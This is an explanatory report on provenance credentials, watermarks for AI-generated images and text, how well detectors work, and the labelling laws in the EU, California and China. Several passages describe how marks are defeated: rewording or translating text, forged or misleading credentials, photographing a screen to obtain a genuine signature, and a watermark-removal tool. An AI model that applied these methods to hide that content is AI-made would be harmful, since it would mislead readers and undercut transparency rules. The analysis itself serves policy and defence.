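Part of the failure began with Meta's own generator. Indicator found that images and videos from meta.ai did not seem to carry Content Credentials, even though Meta sits on the steering committee. IPTC explains that Meta AI writes its "made by AI" note into ordinary, unsigned photo metadata that anyone can change. Google and OpenAI use the same vocabulary for their notes but put them inside a signed credential. LinkedIn apparently looks only for credentials and so missed Meta's files, while Instagram apparently looks only at ordinary metadata and so missed Google's and OpenAI's.

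Pinterest reads both kinds of provenance metadata but could not interpret Google's credentials, which follow a more complex version of the standard than OpenAI's. LinkedIn and Pinterest therefore each recognised two of the three generators, which would explain why both scored 67%. IPTC recommends that every generator write both kinds of metadata. This would take little work, so the mismatch suggests neglect more than technical difficulty. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI labelling law, told Indicator that the results showed the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously".

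The audits tested an easy case. The pictures in the March test came from three large companies that mark their output in some way, and nobody had tried to remove the marks. Someone who wants to deceive can use a generator that adds no mark. The audits also counted labels without measuring how many people noticed them, so the share of viewers who learn anything from a label is probably even lower.

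### The comparison with HTTPS

Supporters often hope that credentials will spread as HTTPS did. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has said that people should be as suspicious of media without credentials as they would be of an unencrypted banking site. *Cryptographic Provenance of C2PA Ain’t Gonna Stop Deepfakes*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, replies that HTTPS was enforced, since browsers check it automatically and card companies threatened merchants who did not use it. Nobody has similar power over individual photographers and video makers. To copy HTTPS, the blogger argues, platforms would have to refuse to show unsigned media, which would leave ordinary people under suspicion.

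The blogger overstates how strict HTTPS enforcement was. Chrome pressured site owners by labeling sites without HTTPS rather than blocking them, so a platform could in principle label unsigned pictures and still show them.

A warning label on unsigned pictures would appear on nearly every picture. Google had the same problem with unencrypted web pages and waited until there were fewer of them before warning users about them. The owner of an old website can encrypt it today, but nobody can go back and have the camera sign a photograph taken in 2015. An archive can sign that photograph now, but the signature proves only that the archive vouches for it. Every screenshot also creates a new file without a history. Unsigned pictures would therefore remain the majority for many years, and a warning on most pictures would mean little.

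HTTPS also depended on fewer parties, since a site that switched to it protected its visitors the same day. A photographer who turns on credentials gains little until editing programs and platforms preserve them, and platforms have little reason to display credentials when few files have them.

A platform can even lose goodwill by displaying provenance metadata. In 2024 Instagram began attaching a "Made with AI" label to pictures that carried certain metadata. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) shows that real photographs received the label after trivial edits with Photoshop's AI tools. Removing a speck of dust was enough to trigger the label, and copying the edited picture into a new file removed it. Photographers were angry, and Meta changed the label to the vaguer "AI info". Fstoppers' *Instagram's Optional AI Labels Are Worse Than No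 Labels at All* points out that such labels flag honest users and miss people who strip the metadata on purpose.

Google comes closest to being a gatekeeper, because it controls Chrome, Search, YouTube and Android. In May 2026 it began adding credential checks to its Gemini app and promised them for Search and Chrome. In the planned Chrome version, described in *Google is trying to make deepfake detection more accessible for everyone* (Weatherbed, 2026), the user selects or circles a picture and asks whether AI made it. The check therefore helps people who are already suspicious, while Chrome's "Not secure" label reached everyone who opened an unencrypted page. Figures in *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) suggest that people seldom ask. Users had run a similar check for Google's hidden watermark 50 million times, when Google had put that watermark in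 more than 100 billion images and videos.

Google also has less to gain from provenance credentials than it had from HTTPS, because the credentials do not protect its advertising business. California will require large platforms to display provenance data from January 2027, so little time remains to show that voluntary display can work there.

Credentials make more sense for an organisation that can sign everything it publishes, because it can point to the missing signature on a forgery even if nobody else has adopted the standard. The public still needs a convenient way to check for the signature. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced in October 2026 that the UK government was trying them on some of its own material.

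### Privacy and identity

Credentials can expose the people they are supposed to help. In *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a report for the nonprofit World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon (2025) warn that the records can contain a precise location and details about the creator. The specification asks companies to make credentials optional and allows them to remove some sensitive details, but companies can ignore this guidance. C2PA's own assessment of possible harms includes loss of control over personal information and pressure to keep silent. Kaye and Dixon add that people can trust a file less if it has no record, so a person who turns credentials off for safety may look less believable.

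Masnick (2026) describes a scenario from a WITNESS report. A documentary filmmaker uses editing software that adds credentials because her distributors require it. She gave her name, email address and country when she installed the software. She later wants to send damning footage of a company to reporters anonymously. The software's records could reveal who she is, even though she used no AI.

Google and Apple address part of this problem. Lynch and Hanna write that nobody can use the certificates on Pixel photographs to link the pictures to one another or to the person who took them. Apple puts the same signature on every Reference Image, and Gregory praises the design for keeping trust in a picture separate from the photographer's identity. A record can therefore prove that a camera took a picture without naming the camera's owner. The filmmaker's risk comes from software that collects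 a name and may attach it to the record. C2PA's rules discourage this but do not prevent it.

### Valid records that mislead

A credential can contradict the file it describes. Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 AI images, put a hidden watermark in each, and attached a signed credential that mentioned only an edit in a photo program. They left out the field that discloses AI use, which is optional, so they did not have to break any cryptography. The credentials passed their check, while the watermark detector correctly identified the images as AI-generated. Someone who ran only one of the checks would not have seen the conflict.

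The researchers then wrote a program that compares the two signals. They tested it on 3,500 images, including honestly labelled ones, unmarked ones, and contradictory ones that they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. It sorted every image correctly. The experiment used one generator, one watermark and a certificate the researchers had made themselves, so a checker that used C2PA's trust list would not have recognised the signer. To get past such a checker, a fraudster would have to get the misleading record from a trusted program. The comparison also fails if the checker cannot read the watermark or the generator never added one.

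A signed photograph can also mislead even when its record contains no false statements. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that software developers pointed out that someone could fool Apple's system by photographing a screen that shows a fake. The signature would be genuine because the sensor did record that light. Gregory notes that Apple checks the raw data for signs of fraud but has not specified whether it looks for pictures of screens. C2PA does not present credentials as proof of truth, but viewers may treat an official-looking badge that way.

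Microsoft, a founder of C2PA, studied these weaknesses in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) and concluded that no single method is reliable. The strongest results came from combining a credential, signed in a secure online system, with a hidden watermark that leads back to it. The researchers still expect government-backed attackers to defeat every method, including this one. Ordinary cameras that work offline cannot provide the same confidence, because their owners may be able to tamper with them. In 2025, a photographer got a Nikon Z6III to sign a picture that another camera had taken, and Nikon revoked its certificates.

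Young and colleagues also warn of "reversal" attacks, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. Someone could discredit a genuine photograph by using AI to change a few unimportant pixels, so that a platform labels the whole picture as AI-made. In 2024, Instagram accidentally labeled photographers' real pictures this way. Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers which parts of a picture were edited, which would expose the trick.

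One recommendation is for companies to consider showing the public only high-confidence results and leaving weaker evidence to forensic specialists. This would reduce false alarms but leave more pictures unlabeled until secure cameras and better-connected software become common.

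## Which AI companies watermarked before the law and which waited

Provenance metadata is attached to a file, so it is lost when someone copies a paragraph out of a chatbot and pastes it into an email. To mark text that will be copied this way, an AI company has to put the signal into the words themselves. Google started doing this in its Gemini chatbot in 2024, when no law required it. Anthropic and OpenAI began only after 2 August 2026, when Article 50 of the EU's AI Act started requiring AI companies to mark generated content. OpenAI had, however, been marking its images since 2024.

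### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where "overcast" and "grey" would both fit. Normally a random number decides between them. In a watermarked model, a secret key and the last few words decide instead, so anyone who has the key can later check whether the words in a passage match the choices the key would produce.

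SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, does this with a tournament. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, describe the steps:

1. The model draws several candidate tokens using its normal probabilities.
2. A formula turns the secret key, the preceding tokens and each candidate into a number, the candidate's g-value. Without the key, these numbers look random.
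3. The candidates meet in knockout rounds, and the higher g-value wins each match.
4. The model writes the overall winner.
5. To check a passage later, a detector with the same key recalculates the g-value of every token and averages them. Watermarked text tends to score higher than other text.

The strength of the signal depends on how much choice the model had. Take a simplified tournament with a single match between two candidates, in which every g-value is 0 or 1 with equal chance. If the candidates are different tokens, the winner scores 1 unless both have 0, so its average score is 3/4. If the model happens to draw the same token twice, there is nothing to choose and the average stays at 1/2. With c as the chance of drawing the same token twice, the average score is:

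c × 1/2 + (1 − c) × 3/4 = 1/2 + (1 − c)/4

When "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, c is 0.5 and the average is 0.625. When the model is 99% sure of the next token, c is about 0.98 and the average is 0.505, barely above the 0.5 of unmarked text.

The key favours "grey" as often as "overcast", so over many sentences each word keeps its original probability. But when several people ask the same question, their answers become more alike, because the key determines the same word choices in the same way.

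OpenAI's method, textGrain, limits how much a watermarking key can reduce the model's freedom to choose words. Its first author, Xiang Li, explains the idea in an interview with the newspaper China Science Daily, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (Fan, 2026). Suppose a model is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold". Half of all possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. A larger shift makes the watermark easier to detect but leaves the model less freedom.

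### Short texts, code and rewriting

A detector needs a threshold high enough that ordinary text rarely crosses it by chance. If every token in the simplified tournament were an even choice between two words, and the company accepted one false alarm per 100 unmarked passages, the detector would catch about nine in ten watermarked passages of 200 tokens but only about one in eight passages of 25 tokens. Real prose has fewer even choices, although real watermarks use more rounds.

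Code is harder to watermark because often only one token will work in a given place. Anthropic says it does not apply the watermark where an exact output is necessary, such as the "4" after "2 + 2 =". Comments in the code can still carry it. Proofreading also leaves little of the watermark, since nearly all the words are the writer's own.

Rewriting damages the watermark most. Each token's score, called a g-value, depends partly on the tokens before it, so changing one word also spoils the scores of the words just after it. If the formula uses the previous four tokens, a token keeps its score only when all five are unchanged. Replacing 10% of the words at random therefore leaves about 59% of the scores intact (0.9 to the power of 5), and replacing 25% leaves about 24%.

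Detection fell similarly steeply in OpenAI's tests of textGrain. According to Fan, the detector found 92% of 400-token passages before editing, 66% after testers replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, and 17% after they replaced 25%. Rewording by a second AI model also badly weakens such watermarks, and Nemecek and colleagues cite research showing that translation removes them.

### Why images came first

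An image watermark changes pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that a detector can find. A picture has millions of pixels, which gives it far more room for a pattern than an email of 100 words. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) points out that a watermark can survive a screenshot, which removes metadata, but that metadata can hold more detail. In May 2026 OpenAI added SynthID, Google's watermark, to its images, and in July it extended SynthID to audio. Anyone can use OpenAI's website to check a picture or recording for these marks.

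Companies also faced political pressure to mark images. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House they would develop watermarks or provenance systems for audio and visual content. The promise did not cover text. Google introduced SynthID for images a month later.

Few companies outside this group were doing the same. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only 38% had adequate watermarking a year before the EU's marking duty began, even though the technology works well for images. A small company whose users want convincing pictures gains little from marking them, and politicians are unlikely to ask it why it hasn't.

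### Three decisions about text

| Company | Images | Text | Who receives marked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID from 2023 | SynthID-Text from 2024 | Users of Gemini's consumer products |
| OpenAI | Content Credentials from 2024, SynthID from May 2026 | textGrain from October 2026 | ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, and business customers anywhere who opt in |
| Anthropic | Content Credentials on supported files from August 2026 | A version of SynthID-Text from August 2026 | Everyone who uses a supported model |

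Google tested its text watermark on nearly 20 million live Gemini answers and found no significant difference in how often users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. It began watermarking text the year the EU adopted the AI Act, so it knew a requirement was coming, but it acted two years before it had to.

Anthropic traces this family of watermarks to a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI. OpenAI built a text watermark and could have been the first company to use one, but it held the tool back. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the tool had been ready for about a year, and that nearly 30% of ChatGPT users in a survey said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked text and a rival did not.

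In response, OpenAI gave reasons unrelated to losing users. It said that people could defeat the watermark by running the text through a translator or another AI model, and that the mark could stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. Nemecek and colleagues cite a third reason from OpenAI's explanation, that even a low error rate would wrongly flag a great deal of text at ChatGPT's scale.

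These reasons and the survey could both have played a part, and OpenAI has not published anything that shows which mattered most. The survey asked about using ChatGPT less, which is milder than leaving, and it measured only intentions. But the reasons OpenAI gave in public still held in October 2026, when it released a text watermark, textGrain, anyway. The main thing that had changed by then was the law. Although textGrain is a newer method, moderate rewording still defeats it, according to OpenAI's own figures.

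Anthropic began watermarking with models launched on or after 2 August 2026. The watermark applies worldwide and users cannot turn it off. The company said it added the mark to comply with EU law and had no lasting way to limit it to one region. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now also lists older models, back to Claude Opus 3. On six of these, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control randomness.

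OpenAI found a way to watermark text by region. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that OpenAI would mark text for eligible EU users of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, over the following weeks. Outside the EU the mark stays off, except for customers who build OpenAI's models into their own products and choose to switch it on.

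A ChatGPT user in Paris may therefore receive marked text while one in Chicago does not. Because the product and company are the same, this difference is unusually direct evidence of what the law added. OpenAI says starting regionally lets it learn, and it hasn't ruled out marking text by default worldwide.

### The reaction to Anthropic's watermark

OpenAI's survey had suggested that some users might leave over a watermark. Within days of Anthropic's decision, dozens of people on X announced they had cancelled their Claude subscriptions over the watermark, according to ifeng's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. Business Insider interviewed four of them. Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy, had cancelled a plan that starts at $100 a month. He worried that the mark would appear on his own writing when Claude had only translated it or checked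 the spelling. Others did not want evidence of AI use in work for their clients, such as code.

Days after the announcement, Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no rise in cancellations. It gave no figures, and customers could have left gradually afterward. Still, dozens of posts are few for a company that had 300,000 business customers a year earlier. The early evidence suggests that far fewer people left than the survey answers might imply.

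The protest was much larger online than in the subscription figures. Nemecek and colleagues describe discussions with thousands of participants, some of whom called the watermark trivially easy to remove and others permanent. A program that its maker said would remove the watermark collected more than 10,000 stars, a form of bookmark, on GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

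### Does the watermark make the answers worse?

The most common complaint was that the watermark would make code worse. Outsiders cannot test this on Claude, because Anthropic does not offer the same model with the watermark turned off. Nemecek and colleagues instead tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two smaller models that anyone can download, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

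Each model answered 500 open-ended questions three times. Only the first answer had a watermark. The second started from the same random number as the first, and the third started from a different one to show how much two ordinary runs differ by chance. The researchers also gave the models 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each, and decided in advance how large a difference would count.

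On prose, the watermark changed the text no more than a new random number did. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to another AI model, shifted by 0.3% for both Gemma and Llama, well inside the 5% limit. A third model compared the answers blind and rated most pairs a tie. The watermarked answers' overall win rate was 0.501 for Gemma and 0.515 for Llama, where 0.5 means no preference.

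Gemma's watermarked programs passed their tests 61.8% of the time, compared with 61.4% for the unmarked ones. Watermarking lowered Llama's pass rate from 63.8% to 60.7%, a drop too large to be chance but much smaller than one would expect from the complaints. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark.

Detection was weak. Set to flag 1% of unmarked text, the detector caught 39% of watermarked prose at 200 tokens, or about 150 words, and 56% to 59% at 400 tokens. On code it scored 0.55 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The complaint about code was therefore mostly about the wrong problem. The watermark barely harms code because it leaves so little signal there, which is a problem for a company legally required to make its output detectable.

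OpenAI's results for textGrain look better. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that at the same false-alarm target, the detector found about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. The rates for mathematics were "substantially lower". The 39% and 80% figures are not directly comparable, because the two tests used different models, subjects and detectors. OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat SynthID-Text in its own comparison, but the documents give no figures for that comparison.

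Neither study tested Claude. Anthropic has not disclosed how strongly it applies the watermark or how predictable a word must be before the watermark no longer affects it. Nemecek and colleagues also used a detector that takes a simple average, while Google offers a trained detector that may do better.

### A mark that can count against its user

A seatbelt takes a little effort to use and protects the person who wears it. A text watermark takes the user no effort, costs them nothing extra and, on the evidence so far, hardly changes the answers. But it mainly helps other people, such as a teacher reading an essay or an editor checking a submission. The user gains almost nothing, and the watermark may reveal AI help that they would rather not disclose.

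In the simple model of adoption, the drawback of watermarking for a company is that users may move to a rival without a watermark, the situation in OpenAI's survey. That risk shrinks if every rival has to mark text too. EU payment law similarly reduced the risk of losing customers for online shops that asked for a second proof of identity at checkout. The AI Act cannot remove the risk entirely, because people who run a downloadable model on their own computers can leave the watermark off.

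Watermarking also exposes some writers more than others. If someone writes an essay in English and asks Claude to fix the commas, the result will probably carry no detectable watermark. If they write it in Portuguese and ask Claude to translate it, the whole text will be watermarked because Claude chose every English word, even though the ideas are still entirely their own. OpenAI's concern about second-language writers was therefore fair, even if it was also convenient for the company.

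Some users feared that the watermark could identify them. Anthropic says that neither its watermark nor the key contains any information about the user, and Google's published method carries none either. But Nemecek and colleagues explain that a company could give each customer a different key and trace a text by finding which key matches. Users couldn't tell this from the text, so they have to trust what the company says.

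### Should text carry a mark?

The best argument for watermarking text is that the alternatives are worse. Commercial AI detectors have no watermark to look for, so they judge style, and studies have found that they flag second-language writers more often. OpenAI withdrew its own style-based detector in 2023 because it was inaccurate. A watermark detector checks only for the watermark, and the company can choose its false-alarm rate. Unlike metadata, a watermark also survives copying and pasting. Li told Fan that the watermark's main practical use is to catch people who paste AI text and pass it on unchanged.

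One argument against watermarking is that people who mean to deceive can reword the text or use an unmarked model, so those most likely to be caught are the ones who saw no reason to hide the mark. Detectors also flag innocent people. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, ten of which came straight from a watermarked chatbot, with a detector that catches 80% of such text and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag eight of the ten and about ten innocent pupils, so more than half of the accusations would be wrong. If 100 of the essays were machine-written, about one accusation in ten would be wrong. The same detector can therefore be fair in one classroom and unfair in another, depending on how many essays are machine-written, which a teacher rarely knows.

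Each company's detector also recognises only that company's watermark, so a teacher would need several detectors, and very few people can use even one. OpenAI gives access to researchers and expert organisations that it has approved. Anthropic's detector is open to some businesses and to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and educational organisations that apply. The companies have reason to limit access, because an attacker with unlimited use of a detector could keep rewording a passage until the watermark was no longer found. But ordinary readers can't check for the watermark, so it brings little of the public benefit that would justify exposing the user.

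A watermark is an easy, useful clue that long, unedited prose came from AI, but it is not enough to accuse anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that a positive result does not prove authorship. Watermarks mostly fail on short messages and code. Companies could settle the dispute about whether watermarking lowers quality by releasing answers from the same model with the watermark on and off, which Nemecek and colleagues say takes a change to one setting. The dispute about tracing users is harder to settle, because an independent auditor would have to inspect how a company assigns its keys, and no organisation yet has the accreditation to do that.

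## What the labelling laws require and how far they are obeyed

Before the EU's marking duty began, most widely used image generators lacked adequate watermarking. Laws in China, the EU and California now require their makers to mark the output. The laws differ on who has to act, and tests from the first weeks of the newer ones found that many companies only partly complied.

### Who must do what under Article 50

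Article 50 of the AI Act distinguishes providers, who make AI tools, from deployers, the organisations and professionals who use them. Its main duties took effect on 2 August 2026.

| Who | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of a chatbot or similar system | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | Cases where this is obvious |
| Maker of a tool that generates images, sound, video or text | Mark the output so that software can read the mark, and make it detectable | Standard editing, and changes that do not substantially alter what the user supplied |
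| Professional or organisation that uses AI to make a deepfake | Disclose that AI made or altered it | A lighter form of disclosure for art, satire and fiction |
| Professional or organisation that publishes AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI wrote or altered it | Text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility |

The maker's mark can be a hidden signal or metadata, but the publisher has to tell the audience directly. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the mark does not fulfil the publisher's duty. An advertising agency that generates a fake celebrity with a tool that marks its output properly must still label the advertisement.

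The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "deepfake" broadly. A picture of an invented person counts if such a person could plausibly exist, but a picture of an elephant driving a car does not. The guidelines also describe limits on the Act's duties. A private person who makes a deepfake for personal reasons and posts it on social media does not have to disclose it, although the tool's maker must still mark the file. Platforms that only spread other people's content have no duty either, though the Commission encourages them to preserve the marks. Makers of AI tools do not have to mark source code, captions, or text that AI has only translated or checked for spelling.

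Some companies mark more than the law requires. Anthropic's watermark covers translations, and OpenAI's covers code, as Bonk reported in *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (2026). Exempting translations would mean sorting requests before answering them, so marking everything is probably simpler. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that the mark falls on proofread text while a fully AI-written article can appear without a label. Such an article can go unlabelled under the exception for edited text, but according to Paul, Weiss, the reviewer needs relevant competence, and a spelling check or a quick sign-off is not enough.

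### Deadlines, fines and enforcers

An amending law gave makers of AI generators on the EU market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to mark their output, as Jarovsky explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The delay did not apply to publishers, who had to disclose deepfakes from August. Nobody has to mark files made before that date.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, it is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000.

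The Commission's AI Office supervises tools whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, which covers the best-known chatbots. National authorities supervise most of the others, and many started late. Few countries had a working authority five weeks before the December deadline. Spain had set up an AI supervision agency in 2024, although 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Poland's digital ministry opened the EU's first national enforcement body of this kind, an AI office, on 28 October. The common technical standards for marking were also unfinished when the deadline passed.

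### The code of practice

The Act requires marking to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as this is technically feasible, but does not specify how. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which six independent experts drafted, gives the details. Makers who sign it promise to put both digitally signed metadata and a hidden watermark in images, sound, video and text files such as PDFs. Text that users copy and paste needs only the watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

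Signatories also promise to provide a free detector. By 2 February 2027 they must make their watermark detectors work together, so that a person with a suspicious picture does not have to try every company's tool. They can do this with a shared detector, for example, or with a readable marker in the file that identifies the right detector.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply either way, so the benefit of signing is mostly a lighter burden of proof. The European Commission has promised signatories that enforcement will focus on whether they follow the code. A company that does not sign has to convince the authorities that its own methods are adequate, and can expect more requests for information.

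The Commission announced about 190 signatories at the end of July, while Indicator counted 82 in August. The code has one section for makers and another for publishers, and both figures are sound because Indicator counted only the makers' section, the only one that includes the promise of a detector. The European Commission (2026) list, updated on 18 November, has 266 signatories. Of these, 103 signed the makers' section and 219 the publishers' section, so 56 signed both.

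Even 103 overstates how many AI generators the code covers, because the makers' section includes Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council, and companies that sell marking software can sign it too. Among large AI companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, but Adobe, ElevenLabs, HeyGen, Midjourney, Suno, TikTok and xAI did not. Unlike the carmakers' braking pledge, which covered nearly the whole American market, the code lacks several of the best-known makers of synthetic pictures, voices and music.

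### California's act and its amendment

California's AI Transparency Act, which covers images, video and audio but not text, also took effect on 2 August 2026. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the original duties, which applied to makers whose generators had more than a million monthly users. They had to embed a hidden record of the maker, the system and its version, the date, and a unique identifier, offer users a visible label, and give the public a free detection tool. Only state authorities can sue, and the penalty is $5,000 per violation per day, so one violation that lasts a year could cost $1.8 million.

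Eight weeks later California rewrote much of this. On 30 September it enacted SB 1000, which took effect at once. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) lists the changes:

- The million-user threshold is gone, so the act now covers any generator that is publicly accessible in the state.
- Makers no longer have to offer a visible label.
- A "disclosure verification tool" replaces the detection tool. It can come from another company, and the maker can limit access to prevent misuse.
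- The hidden record is not required after minor changes such as cropping or colour adjustment.

The last change should prevent some of the false alarms that angered photographers on Instagram in 2024. The other changes extend the law to many more companies but require less of each.

From 1 January 2027, large platforms must also look for provenance data in the files people post and show it to users, and websites that host AI generators for others may not knowingly offer ones that leave out the hidden record. From 1 January 2028, makers of cameras and recorders sold in California must build in provenance records and turn them on by default. That would end the standoff between camera makers and publishers, at least on the camera makers' side. The details of the platform rules could still change. Morgan Lewis noted in August that legislators were considering another bill, AB 2713, to rework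 them.

### China, India and South Korea

China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, bind the most parties. Makers must add a visible label to AI-generated files and a hidden one in the metadata. A mandatory national standard sets details such as the minimum size of the visible label. Platforms must check the metadata of uploaded files and tell viewers when a file is AI-generated. If the metadata is missing, the platform must label the file as possibly AI-generated when the uploader says they used AI, or as suspected AI-generated when the platform itself finds traces of AI. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content with AI and check the labelling of those that do. Users can get a file without the visible label only if they accept responsibility for it, and the maker must then keep a record for at least six months.

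The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, began by ordering apps to correct their labelling or by removing them from stores. In February 2026 it announced that it had penalised more than 13,000 accounts and removed over 540,000 posts in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. These figures suggest serious enforcement, but also that a lot of unlabelled material was still appearing online five months after the rules began.

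Since February 2026, India has required prominent labels and, where feasible, lasting metadata on synthetic media. Large social platforms there must also ask uploaders to declare AI content. South Korea's AI Basic Act has required companies to label AI-generated content since January 2026, but the government has promised not to fine them for at least the first year.

### The detector census of August 2026

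In August 2026 Indicator and WITNESS looked for the detectors that the EU and Californian laws require. They chose thirteen companies whose web traffic exceeded California's original threshold: the seven that had not signed the makers' section of the code, plus Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. They left out Anthropic because its models do not generate photorealistic images or videos.

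Across 243 tests, seven of the thirteen companies appeared to have no public detector of their own. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every image from its own generator. This is a modest requirement, since the detector only has to find a mark that its owner put there. A miss means the generator left the mark out or the detector failed to read it.

The seven companies without a detector may not be the same seven that stayed out of the code. ElevenLabs, for example, launched a public checker for its own audio in 2023. The census took place within weeks of the laws taking effect, when the duty already applied in California but older systems in the EU still had until December to comply. Some of the companies without a detector could since have complied without building one, because SB 1000 lets them rely on another company's tool.

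Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that large companies were still struggling to let people check whether a text came from their tools on the day the European grace period ended. Scott Aaronson, whose work inspired the current text watermarks, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" at the lack of effective detectors for the public. Regulators have not had time to finish a case about an older system. Repeating the census now would show which companies were waiting for the deadline and which are ignoring it.

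### What decides whether such a law works

A regulator can prescribe either a method or a result. China prescribes much of the method, which makes compliance easy to check because an inspector can measure a label. The EU prescribes a result, which leaves makers free to adopt better techniques. But its code calls for a "high level of reliability" without giving a number, whereas the American braking standard gives the exact speeds at which a car must avoid a collision. The code also lists word substitution and paraphrasing among the ordinary changes that a mark should survive where technically feasible. OpenAI's detector misses most passages after moderate rewording. Whether that is good enough depends on what is feasible, and OpenAI knows more about that than any regulator.

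Lawmakers also have to decide whether to bind the maker, the platform or both. A mark that no platform reads reaches almost nobody. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge as saying that people engage much less with media once they know that AI made it. Platforms earn money from engagement, so they have a commercial reason to keep labels small or leave them out. A mandate is therefore likely to add most if it binds platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act obliges the largest platforms to reduce risks such as disinformation, but lets them choose how.

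| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers text | Yes | No | Yes |
| Platforms must read and show marks | No, only encouraged | From January 2027 | Since September 2025 |
| Who can check a file | Anyone for images, sound and video; approved experts for most text | Anyone, within reasonable limits | Mainly the platforms |

The code lets companies restrict text detectors to groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because weak results could mislead ordinary users. The restriction is meant to last only until detectors improve, but the code sets no end date. Pupils accused of cheating therefore usually cannot run the check themselves.

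The companies mostly test their own marks. Until official benchmarks exist, signatories use internal ones, and the authorities can ask for the documents. American carmakers also certify their own cars, but NHTSA buys and tests cars, and IIHS publishes independent crash results every year. The nearest equivalents for AI marks are a small publication and a human rights group, and neither can demand a company's records.

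### Open-weight models and small foreign tools

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. Watermarks are hard to keep on such models because the software often adds them in a separate step after the model generates its output. When Stable Diffusion, an early open image generator, came out in 2022, users could turn off its watermark by deleting one line of code. Developers can train the watermark into the model itself, but further training can weaken it.

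The law also leaves a gap for openly licensed AI. Under the European Commission's guidelines, Article 50 covers a complete AI tool even if its licence is open, but not a bare model. A company that publishes only a model therefore doesn't have to mark its output, while a business that builds an app on that model counts as the app's maker and does. Someone who runs the model privately at home is unlikely to have any duty. The code asks makers of openly licensed tools only to advise users in the documentation not to remove metadata, because an open licence lets people change the software.

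California's 2027 rule for hosting websites is meant to close the gap where generators are distributed. Under another rule, a maker that knows a business has altered a licensed generator so that it no longer complies has 72 hours to end the licence or send a warning. The business then has 96 hours to fix the generator or stop using it. But makers do not have to look for such changes, hosts are liable only for what they know about, and neither rule applies to copies that people have already downloaded.

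Small foreign tools escape the labelling laws because they are hard to penalise. The AI Act applies to any company that offers its tool in the EU, wherever the company is based, but an anonymous website with no European office or bank account can ignore a fine. Nor can a government block a website by refusing to register it, as it can with a car that lacks airbags, because websites need no registration. App stores and payment companies are best placed to exclude such tools, but of the three laws, only China's requires app stores to check.

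These gaps matter most for deliberate deception. People also share a lot of AI content without meaning to deceive anyone, but most of it probably comes from a few big companies, such as Google, that mark their images.

### Objections and replies

Small companies object to the cost, because although adding a mark is cheap, running a detector for the public means paying for servers indefinitely. The code reduces this cost by letting a company use marks and detectors from its model supplier or another firm. A company with fewer than a million monthly users can also charge for heavy use if its detector is expensive to run. Under the Act, what a company must achieve also depends partly on cost.

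A stronger objection is that the methods are immature. Paul, Weiss concludes that the available technology cannot yet do everything the rules require, or at least that the Commission has not settled on which methods to standardise. The Commission answers that no maker has to use a solution that is not yet on the market. American policy on airbags was stricter, as a court in 1972 let regulators require a device that was still in development. The Commission's position protects companies from impossible demands, but it also means that the law will only be as strict as the best available method allows.

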